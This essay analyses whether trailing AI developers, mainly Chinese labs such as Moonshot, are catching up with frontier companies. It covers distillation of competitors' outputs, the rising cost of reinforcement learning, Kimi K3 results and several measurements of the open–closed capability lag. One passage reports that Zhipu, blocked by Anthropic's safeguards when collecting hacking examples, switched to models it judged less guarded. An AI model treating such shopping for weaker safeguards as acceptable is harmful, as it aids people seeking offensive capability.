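The large volumes of data involved show that these companies thought distillation was worthwhile, but not how much it improved their models. Anthropic said in February that their progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. According to CyberScoop, three US agencies inferred in a joint advisory in September that distillation is a critical part of China's AI industrial policy, based on the scale of the campaigns. Toner thinks distillation gives Chinese developers a real boost but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up.

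The most detailed assessment is *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects by Nathan Lambert, who helped build Olmo 3. He dismisses DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as too few to matter. He estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. A similar dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion, and the 2023 imitation experiments used at most 0.15 billion. Moonshot and MiniMax's data is enough to improve a model noticeably, but adding it to a training recipe is difficult, and answers from a given teacher model sometimes make the student worse. Lambert does not think distillation is crucial to these companies' post-training, or that anyone could easily measure its effect on the lag.

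He also describes distillation as a way to get more compute. A company that cannot buy enough chips can pay for answers that another developer's chips produced. This explains why trailing developers with few chips would use distillation heavily even if each answer helped only a little.

In July, after Moonshot had released Kimi K3, Lambert argued in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the benefit of distillation was shrinking. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers used to account for most of the improvement after pre-training, but reinforcement learning now accounts for much more of it than before. A student model has to do its own reinforcement learning, because it learns from the successes and mistakes in its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing used in reinforcement learning, and another model's attempts cannot replace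 them. Distillation helps most when a developer enters a field where it has no data of its own. Lambert put the gain in such a field at "a few months" in *Open models recap*, a podcast with Brand from the same month.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning makes distillation more important, because followers can use the strongest American models to grade their own models' attempts. Lambert replies that a large run involves tens of millions of attempts, and that having a frontier model grade them all would be slow and extremely expensive. According to Anthropic's September figures, Alibaba alone collected 151 million exchanges in three months, which weakens Lambert's point about scale. Lambert still has the stronger argument for now, because Anthropic says Alibaba turned the reasoning it collected into fine-tuning data, and the grading that Anthropic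 describes at DeepSeek in February was on a small scale.

Anthropic, by contrast, reports that in its own research distillation significantly improved coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected, and that the gains spread to subjects the exchanges hardly mentioned. If so, distillation would be more useful than the narrow results on MATH suggest. But Anthropic published no scores or sample sizes, so nobody can compare its finding with Ho's severalfold estimate. Anthropic also campaigns for tighter export controls on chips, while Lambert builds and promotes open models, so both have an interest in the positions they take.

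The heaviest users of distillation do not seem to have moved furthest ahead of other trailing developers, which suggests that distillation is not the main driver of progress. In July, Lambert and Brand ranked Moonshot and Zhipu as the top developers of open models, with Alibaba and DeepSeek a step below, although Alibaba had collected far more from Claude than Moonshot or Zhipu had. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic can count only the exchanges it detected on its own service, and newly collected data takes time to reach a finished model.

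Moonshot's dependence on chips also suggests that distillation replaces only part of the compute a trailing developer lacks. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. However good the model it distills from, a trailing developer still needs its own chips for pre-training and reinforcement learning.

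### What happens if leaders cut off access

Leaders can make distillation harder by withholding their best models from the public. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. Restrictions on what a public model will do can also help. Zhipu tried to collect examples of hacking from Fable, gave up when Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model, which it thought had weaker safeguards.

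But withholding a model costs money. In February, Lambert thought no leading company would soon stop selling direct access to its models, because that access is a basic part of the business. Detection is imperfect, and Toner warns that stricter checks would also block legitimate customers.

Losing access to frontier models' outputs might not set trailing developers back very far. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, considers these outputs an excellent way to start teaching a model to reason but doubts that Chinese developers would slow down much without them. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects a temporary setback that would hurt independent companies like Moonshot most, because large technology companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of data from their own products.

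Followers can also learn from each other. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. Lambert says that a leading open dataset for teaching reasoning still relies on QwQ-32B, an old and fairly small Alibaba model, because researchers who tried stronger teachers have not improved on it. Nobody knows why. If weaker teachers work as well, followers gain less from the newest Claude's outputs and would lose less if their access were cut off.

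Leaders also distil their own models, with better access to the teacher model than followers have. Toner notes that Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. A leader can use the teacher's full probabilities and unedited reasoning, and can choose a teacher that no outsider has seen. The follower's remaining advantage is that it did not have to pay to develop the teacher.

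### Whether a student can pass its teacher

A student model trained to imitate a teacher can end up somewhat better than the teacher. Suppose the teacher solves a certain kind of problem in 30% of attempts. A developer can give it each problem ten times, keep only the answers that pass an automatic check, and train the student on those. If the attempts are independent, at least one of the ten will be right about 97% of the time, so the student learns from correct solutions to nearly every problem and may solve more of them on the first attempt than the teacher does. A developer can also combine teachers that are good at different things.

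Lambert gives a real example of a distilled model passing an older, larger one. For a time, probably around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was ahead of the larger Opus, and he credits much of this to good distillation from versions of Opus inside the company. But Anthropic owned both models, so the company moved further ahead.

An outsider faces a delay that Anthropic did not. Suppose a follower releases its student four months after the teacher came out, while the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year. By then the leader has 2.2 times the effective compute it had when it released the teacher. If the student only matches the teacher, *R* is at least 2.2, however few resources the distillation took. If the leader had also kept the teacher private for three months before releasing it, the minimum would be 3.8.

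To overtake the leader, the follower needs something that the leader's outputs do not contain, such as a new training method or better tasks for reinforcement learning. Distillation can help indirectly by saving compute for that research, and Ho accepts that a developer close behind the frontier is better placed to move ahead after a breakthrough of its own. But the saving shrinks as the follower catches up, because there is less left to learn from the leader's model. A follower that caught up would have to pay the full cost of the next advance, as the leader does now. If it then took the lead with an open-weight model, the former leader could train on that model's outputs.

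## Whether enhancements stay cheap as developers scale them up

The catch-up argument depends on enhancements needing little compute compared with training the base model. Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute of pre-training, but reinforcement learning has since grown far beyond that. If improving a base model takes as much compute as training it, a trailing developer needs a lot of compute for both.

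### How reinforcement learning became a large expense

Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Researchers then found ways to use much more compute for reinforcement learning on reasoning. After that, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute.

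Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to train further. With the new methods, spending the same $2 million on a base model that cost $20 million would give about the same overall performance and cut the total from $202 million to $22 million. OpenAI took this approach with GPT-5, which started from a smaller model than GPT-4.5 but beat it at tasks such as coding and search.

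OpenAI could presumably have done better by applying the same reinforcement learning to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company did not have time. Reinforcement learning on a larger model requires slower and costlier experiments, as well as practice tasks that take time to design, and Anthropic was already ahead in coding. GPT-5's training run was therefore cheap partly because OpenAI did not yet know how to spend more on it productively. The saving also applied only to the final run, while OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

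Reinforcement learning could grow quickly at first because it started so small. The table shows how this growth affects the total cost of a hypothetical model with $200 million of pre-training.

| Reinforcement learning | Total cost | Share spent after pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $202 million | 1% |
| $20 million | $220 million | 9% |
| $200 million | $400 million | 50% |
| $2 billion | $2.2 billion | 91% |

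The first tenfold increase raises the total cost by only 9%, while the third multiplies it by 5.5. Epoch AI mentions an estimate that developers could scale up this kind of training tenfold every four months, going from the top row to the bottom in a year. In September 2025, it did not expect such growth to last much more than another year.

In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that spending on this stage was still "small for all players". SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, found the same that June. The figures for 2026 are much higher but less reliable. Signal to Noise's *4 AI Numbers that Surprised Me This Week*, from February, says that 80% of the compute for training frontier models now goes into post-training, but gives no source. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) gives a firmer example, Composer 1.5, a coding model from the software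 company Cursor. Cursor disclosed that it had scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same base model, using more compute than the base model's pre-training. Digital Applied concludes that post-training now exceeds pre-training at the frontier companies too, but one Cursor model is weak evidence for that.

Counting operations also understates the cost of reinforcement learning relative to pre-training. In one set of cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 15–35% of their maximum speed in pre-training but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of the time generating attempts. At the midpoints of those ranges and a rental price of $2.25 per chip-hour, 10^25 operations would cost about $25 million in pre-training and $51 million in reinforcement learning.

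Developers pay this because the results are good. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so post-training alone drove its progress for 18 months. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) reproduces figures from Kaplan in which GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index, o1 scores 142.5 and o3 scores 149, although all three have a pre-training loss between 0.902 and 0.904.

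### Techniques that level off and techniques that keep paying

Some enhancements stop improving after a small amount of spending. For example, once a developer has connected a model to a calculator, spending another $100 million on the connection achieves nothing. But if a technique keeps improving as spending grows, the developer with the most money benefits most.

Suppose a technique doubles a developer's effective compute for $1 million and doubles it again with each tenfold increase in spending, so $10 million buys a fourfold gain. The leader starts with ten times the follower's effective compute and also spends ten times as much on the technique. The table compares a technique whose gain stops growing at $10 million with one whose gain keeps growing.

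| Follower's spending | Leader's spending | *R* if gains stop at $10 million | *R* if gains never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 10 | 10 |
| $1 million | $10 million | 20 | 20 |
| $10 million | $100 million | 10 | 20 |
| $100 million | $1 billion | 10 | 20 |

Both techniques widen the gap at first. With the limited one, the follower eventually gets the full benefit too, and *R* returns to ten, the original gap in compute. With the unlimited technique, *R* stays at 20, and the lag in the hypothetical case stays at 15.6 months instead of 12. More generally, if the gain is proportional to spending raised to the power *b*, *R* grows by a factor of (leader's spending ÷ follower's spending)^*b*. Here *b* is about 0.3, so a leader that spent 100 times as much as the follower would raise *R* to 40.

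The best-known public evidence on reinforcement learning is a chart that OpenAI published with o1. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's reading of it. On a mathematics competition, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33% to 66%, or some 16 points for each tenfold increase. Using 100 times more compute to let the model think for longer raised the score more, from about 20% to 80%. At those rates, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times more compute to match that rise.

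On this chart, reinforcement learning is expensive but keeps helping over the range that OpenAI plotted, which ends at a score of about 66%. Within that range, a developer with a tenth of the leader's reinforcement learning budget would score about 16 points lower on that test. Epoch AI warns against relying on the slopes, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis and plotted few data points. Better methods can also make the slope steeper. In one study at much smaller scale, an improved recipe gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as DeepSeek's GRPO method. A follower that learned the better recipe would get more for its money. But if the leader used it too, a budget ten times larger would put the leader twice as many points ahead.

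Moonshot thinks the size of the base model limits what post-training can do. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the company argued in July 2026 that developers of open models had moved fast on reinforcement learning and longer thinking but had mostly kept their base models at around a trillion weights. If they kept improving post-training without enlarging their base models, their models would become more alike and fall further behind the best closed ones. On this view, a follower can raise the limit only by paying for a larger pre-training run.

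Full-scale reinforcement learning is also becoming harder for small teams. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) compares this to the start of 2023, when the resources needed for pre-training were putting it out of their reach. He thinks the problem can be solved with enough funding and commitment. Teams can also hire others to do some of the work. For example, the start-up Applied Compute fine-tunes Kimi K3 for customers, though Feng and Bertoncini (2026) report in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* that they had to redesign parts of their training software to handle a model that large.

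### The cost of running a model for longer

Reinforcement learning often teaches a model to make good use of long answers, and each long answer costs money to generate. A company can spread the cost of training over all its users, but the cost of running the model grows with each question. Ord expects this to remain a heavy burden. Epoch AI replies that the price of any fixed level of capability falls quickly, by a factor of very roughly five to ten a year.

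On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 43 million tokens to score 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about five million in December. After allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. At the fastest rate Epoch AI considers, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Falling costs help a follower reach an earlier frontier level but do less to narrow the gap at any given date, because the leader's costs fall as well. Epoch AI suspects that the trend looks faster on benchmarks than it is in ordinary use, since small distilled models do unusually well on benchmarks.

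Whether people can afford to run a model many times on each task depends mainly on how many tasks they have. In July 2026, Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task on the tests of Artificial Analysis (2026). At that price, someone with one important problem could make 100 attempts for $94, but a company making 100 attempts at each of a million tasks a day would pay $94 million a day.

Trailing developers' price advantage has also shrunk as their models have improved. Moonshot's K3 cost $0.94, close to the $1.04 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and about half the $1.80 of Claude Opus 4.8. Two weaker Chinese models cost much less, at $0.32 for GLM-5.2 and $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, compared with $4 for the earlier K2.6.

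A model is still expensive to run after its weights have been downloaded. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends running the model on 64 or more AI chips. Volunteers and companies can shrink a model by storing each weight less precisely. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, which was shrunk this way, fits on a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. A university department might be able to afford such a server, but it could handle only a small share of a popular product's traffic.

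Serving customers also takes chips that developers could use for reinforcement learning. Moonshot paused new subscriptions after launching K3 because it did not have enough compute. Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, according to Epoch AI. But others still control most of the world's AI compute, and some of it is available to rent.

Nobody has properly measured the gap at very high spending. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown points out that a reliable test can take dozens of queries on each of hundreds of problems. If each query used $1 million of compute, testing one new model could cost billions of dollars. Published scores therefore reflect performance on modest budgets, and the gap between a frontier model and a trailing one could be larger or smaller when both run for much longer.

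### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's two flagship releases of 2026 are unusually informative because both use the same base model. Kimi K3, launched on 16 July, has 2.8 trillion weights, about 104 billion of them active for each token, while the K2 models had one trillion in total. Moonshot says that a better design and better training methods also made K3 about 2.5 times as compute-efficient as K2.

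Moonshot already used a great deal of reinforcement learning to train K3. It trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three domains and three levels of reasoning effort, and distilled them into a single model. Across training and testing, it created 51.2 million *sandboxes*, isolated virtual machines in which a model can run code safely.

虎嗅网's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro followed K3 by 99 days, with the same number of weights and no new pre-training. Moonshot instead used much more compute for reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task at once. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* says that each increment brought "stable, predictable returns". Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) collects the following results from Artificial Analysis.

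| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (programming through a command line) | 13% | 67% |
| AutomationBench-AA (work in business software) | 58% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 47% | 52% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 59% | 61% |
| CritPt (physics) | 23% | 25% |
| Intelligence Index (overall) | 44 | 55 |

K3.1 Pro's big improvements came on tasks where it takes many actions and uses tools. On difficult science questions, it gained only a few points and stayed behind Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and 32% on CritPt. The jump on Terminal-Bench probably overstates the general gain in programming, since K3.1 Pro's score on Moonshot's own test of long programming jobs rose only from 56% to 61%. Some large gaps also remain in Moonshot's own results, such as on Terminal-Bench Science, where K3.1 Pro scored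 38% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 68%.

*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the overall index. K3 was 14 points behind it, and K3.1 Pro was three points behind. In July, on an earlier version of the index with a different scale, K3 had scored 57.1 and the leader, Claude Fable 5, had scored 59.9 (*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*). Moonshot was about three points behind the leading model in both months, which suggests that the extra reinforcement learning mostly made up for what the leaders had gained in between.

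Moonshot does somewhat better on lag. By Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, because Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score on 1 September. The lag therefore fell by 31 days between the two releases. Release dates are the fair comparison because a model's lag grows by a day every day until a better open model replaces it. K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December, and K3, counted in the same way, would have been about 195 days behind by early November.

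Even that fall may be partly due to timing. Frontier scores rise in steps as companies release new models, so a slightly different score for K3.1 Pro could have matched a model from several weeks earlier or later. The measure also uses the date the weights were released, although Moonshot had been selling access to K3.1 Pro since 23 October, when the model was only 52 days behind Fable 5.1.

The case is some evidence that trailing developers will catch up. Moonshot recovered 11 of 14 index points in about three months without repeating the most expensive part of the work. It also published the weights, so other developers can start from the improved model.

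It is not known whether the improvement was cheap, because Moonshot has described the additional compute only as "substantially larger". Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the announcement is a launch post, not a technical report. The extra reinforcement learning was a cheap enhancement if it took a twentieth of the compute used to pre-train K3, but if it took as much as the pre-training, Moonshot in effect paid for a second large training run. The price of using the model fell by a third, to $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, but a company can cut prices for many reasons. Moonshot can afford more than most trailing developers. It told investors that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion by August, up from $300 million in June.

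The comparison does not perfectly isolate reinforcement learning either. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026) points out that Moonshot also changed the data for *mid-training*, a stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning, to reduce the model's hacking ability. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of distilling Claude, which, if true, could also have affected the comparison.

The need for a large base model is one reason to expect the leaders to stay ahead. Moonshot could run this much reinforcement learning on a 2.8-trillion-weight model only because it had already paid to pre-train one, which most trailing developers have not done. Anthropic also kept improving its own models, and by 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the index that Raschka uses, compared with 337 for K3.1 Pro. According to 虎嗅网, Moonshot also intends to make its next flagship even larger, which will mean another expensive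 pre-training run.

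## What measured lags between open and closed models show

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a single case. If cheap enhancements were helping trailing developers in general catch up, the lag should shrink across many models and tests as the techniques spread. Several groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, and their typical figures range from about two to ten months.

Estimates of the lag differ even for a single model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) covered the July 2026 launch of Kimi K3, when the model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a public test of website coding. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi put the model at least four months behind the closed frontier and guessed that the lag was six months.

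### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI found that between January 2023 and October 2025, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, or seven points on its Capabilities Index (ECI). For each score on the index, it measured the time between when a closed model first reached that score and when an open model matched it. It counted scores as matching if the difference between them was not statistically significant. For example, DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126, so DeepSeek-V2 counts as having matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4 came out.

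The central estimate of the average lag is 3.5 months, but the 90% confidence interval is wide, from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap also varied a lot over the period and once disappeared. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

For 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and a score gap of eight points. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which that model could still have matched the closed frontier. It randomly resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated every model's score each time, and counted an open model as matching a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open model's central score to be higher than the closed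 model's, the average lag is six months.

Kimi K2.6 shows how much the measured lag depends on the rule. Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026, and it scores 151.6. The closed frontier passed that score on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), so the strict rule puts K2.6 five months behind on its release day. But the uncertainty range for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. Suppose it beat GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2) in at least 5% of the recalculations but beat every later leader less often than that. The looser rule would then put it level with the frontier of early February, about two and a half months before its release. The looser rule counts a trailing model as level with any leader it has a small chance of beating, so the measured lag shrinks as the scores become less certain.

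The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models fell further behind. It is well within the uncertainty of the first figure, and Epoch AI changed its procedure between the two estimates. The two score gaps are not strictly comparable either, because each new version of the index changes the scores of older models. For example, o3 was four to six points behind GPT-5 in the October 2025 version, depending on the settings, but less than three points behind in the May 2026 version.

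Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models have trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. That average is longer than the three-month figure, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. One reason for the difference is that this estimate treats two models as equal only if their scores are within one point, a much narrower margin than a statistical tie. Another is that the Chinese series leaves out Llama 3.1 405B, the American model that briefly closed the gap.

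### Other ways of counting

The LessWrong study that timed DeepSeek's R1 against o1-preview uses 17 separate benchmarks rather than a combined index. Nine are public and eight are private, meaning that their questions are not openly available. On most tests, the study sets a threshold at every 5% of the score and measures the time between the first closed model passing it and the first open model doing so. About 110 of these timings met the study's standards.

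Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. On both kinds of test, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Counting only Chinese open models clearly widened the gap before Llama 3.1 but made little difference from then on, which fits Epoch AI's higher figure for China.

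Few benchmarks have results for every important model, so the study depends on many small judgments about whether a given timing is fair. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgments, and the researchers overruled some of them. Many of the older scores come from the developers themselves. The first model to pass a given score may also have been lucky, and closed models usually get more chances to be lucky because benchmark organisers test more of them.

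The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, about eight months behind the leading American models, which is close to the figure for private tests. CAISI used nine tests in five fields. Two of the tests, a private set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2 and a software engineering test that CAISI built, used questions that should not have been in anyone's training data.

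Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) reach a more optimistic result for open models in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, published by SemiAnalysis. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began each era. Each era has its own tests, most of which they ran themselves, and its own composite score, in which the best result on each test counts as 100.

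In the reasoning era, DeepSeek's R1 began 12.1 points behind OpenAI's o1-preview, and an updated version closed that gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era, but their conclusion rests on only three eras and depends on which models and tests they chose to represent each one. The LessWrong study treats the original R1 as having matched o1-preview on several tests after 4.3 months, about half the time that Cloutier and colleagues give.

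Raschka measures the lag on the day a model's weights become public, using an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek's R1 130 days, and Kimi K3 95 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, was 175 days behind. The lag did not decline steadily between July 2024 and December 2026.

| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
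|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | Best open and closed models on the ECI; statistical ties count as level | About 3 months (7 points) |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | The same, checked daily | 4 months (8 points) |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026, stricter rule | The open model must score higher | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and American models; scores within one point count as level | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
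| LessWrong study, 2026 | Nine public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| LessWrong study, 2026 | Eight private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models on nine tests | About 8 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Time to match the first models of the agent era | 4.8 to 6 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Major open models on the day their weights came out | Roughly 2 to 6 months |

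The measured lags differ partly because of when each was measured, since a model's lag keeps growing until a better open model replaces it. Raschka measures the lag at release, while Epoch AI's daily averages also include later days. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release, but its daily average over its time as the best open model would have been about 145 days.

### The choice of tests

Kimi K3's estimated lag differs about threefold between two indexes. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary estimate of its ECI score. Each result is a range because the frontier advances in steps. On the ECI, K3 falls between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so the lag depends on which of those two models is used as the reference point.

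The Intelligence Index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, where K3 is strong. The ECI accounts for each test's difficulty and how well it separates good models from weaker ones, and it covers more mathematics. On FrontierMath, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older. scaling01 therefore treats the Intelligence Index as a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI as a better measure of general ability.

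The lag varies even more by subject. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 Epoch AI report that put it at five to 22 months, depending on the task. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts the lag in hacking at six to seven months.

Extrapolating from one index can go badly wrong. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, published in June 2026, Dborin (2026) showed that the lag on the Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and that a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December. But Dborin also found that the average lag across 18 measures from Artificial Analysis had stayed just under five months throughout. On 3 December, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind on a related index.

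### Training for public tests

A developer can raise its score on a public test by building training tasks that resemble the test, or by failing to remove the test's questions from its training data. If trailing developers do this more than leaders, public tests will understate how far behind they are. Epoch AI gives this as one reason to think its four-month figure is too low.

Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, suspects that the leading Chinese developers concentrate slightly more on benchmarks than their American rivals, but he thinks it would be very wrong to attribute their success to that. He also says followers benefit from how training environments (sets of practice tasks for reinforcement learning) are sold. Frontier companies pay enormous prices for new ones, and followers buy them later at a steep discount. A follower can then keep up on the skills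 that popular tests cover while remaining far behind on less familiar ones. Lambert notes that open models lag badly on some tests, such as ARC-AGI-2 and WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning problems, but do surprisingly well on countless others.

Poorly configured hosting may also contribute to the difference between public and private tests. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and use an outside host that promises not to store data. Some hosts set the model up badly, which can lower its score by an amount that is hard to detect. Open models would then look further behind than they are, especially on private tests.

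Some private tests may favour closed models in another way. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material, and testing closed models on ARC means sending its questions to the companies' servers. The true lag in general ability could therefore be shorter than the eight to ten months measured on private tests.

The lag could also be longer than the tests suggest. Private tests, like public ones, tend to use tasks that are easy to mark, and developers train heavily on such tasks. The LessWrong study speculates that frontier companies have a bigger lead in ordinary work because they have more varied data and more feedback from business customers. Cloutier and colleagues' experience fits this. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their composite, but they still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it.

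Different testers do not always report the same scores, either. According to a commenter on the LessWrong study, CAISI measured 79% for GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-2, while the test's organisers measured 85%. Comparing CAISI's 46% for DeepSeek V4 Pro with the organisers' scores for American models would therefore exaggerate the lag.

### Looking backward, looking forward and unreleased models

All the lags in the table look backward, from a trailing model to the time when the frontier was at the same level. Someone planning ahead may want to know how long trailing developers will take to reach today's frontier. This forward-looking lag requires a forecast, and it can be longer. If the score gap is *S* points, the leader gains *a* points a month and the follower gains *b*, then

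backward-looking lag = *S* / *a*

forward-looking lag = *S* / *b*

The backward-looking and forward-looking lags are equal only if both developers improve at the same rate. scaling01 fitted trends of 18.1 ECI points a year for Anthropic, excluding its restricted model Mythos Preview, and 13.8 for Moonshot. At those rates, if Moonshot trails by eight points, the backward-looking lag (the time since Anthropic was at Moonshot's current level) is 5.3 months, and the forward-looking lag (the time Moonshot needs to reach Anthropic's current level) is seven months.

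scaling01 also forecast when Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations on 7 April 2026. Moonshot's trend led to a date in late December, a lag of 8.6 months, and the overall Chinese trend to a lag of 11 months. On the index that Raschka uses, Moonshot seems to have been quicker. K3.1 Pro scores above Fable 5, which scaling01 rates about level with Mythos Preview, and Moonshot launched it six and a half months after Anthropic's April release. But Moonshot does better on Artificial Analysis's indexes than on the ECI, so this does not settle whether the forecast was too pessimistic.

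Measurements based on release dates also leave out the time when frontier companies use a model privately. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, but the public could not use a model of that strength until Fable 5 came out on 9 June, 105 days later. Raschka put Amazon's Ergo 175 days behind, counting from Fable 5's release. If the February version was already as good as Fable 5, Ergo was 280 days, or about nine months, behind what Anthropic had in private.

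Trailing developers have unreleased models too, so the bias depends on which side waits longer. scaling01 thinks that more thorough safety testing by American companies could add about a month to the gap. Cloutier and colleagues point out that such delays are not new, since OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. These delays make the lag look too short, but they distort the trend only if their length is changing.

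### Whether trailing developers are gaining ground

The measurements differ on whether the gap is narrowing or widening. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the gap between the leading open and closed models had narrowed since January 2025, while the LessWrong study found that it had widened since then. According to Mozilla, the gap on the ECI was five points on 1 September 2026, compared with Epoch AI's average of eight for the first part of the year. The drop may be real, but the five-point reading came only a few weeks after Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, when the gap was likely to be unusually small.

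Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, measured catch-up using ratings from LM Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the top model and the tenth-ranked one fell by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth fell by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold, so many more companies can now make a model whose answers people like nearly as much as the leader's. These ratings may be weak evidence about the hardest work, because a stronger model has less chance to stand out on the everyday questions people often ask.

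Raman and colleagues also studied 106 occasions on which one of 12 developers replaced its best model. They compared ratings in eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. When a developer's gap to its best rival in a category was ten points larger, its next model improved by 4.8 points more in that category, after adjusting for differences between developers, categories and periods.

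Regression to the mean could produce this pattern without any real catching up. If a model gets an unluckily low rating in mathematics, its gap to the best rival will look too large, and its successor will probably appear to improve more than it really did. To estimate the size of this effect, Raman and colleagues split 116,257 user votes at random into two halves and rated the same models separately from each half. Any catch-up between the halves had to be spurious, and it came to one point for every ten points of gap. A second method gave 1.4 points. Noise in the ratings can therefore explain only a small part of the 4.8 points.

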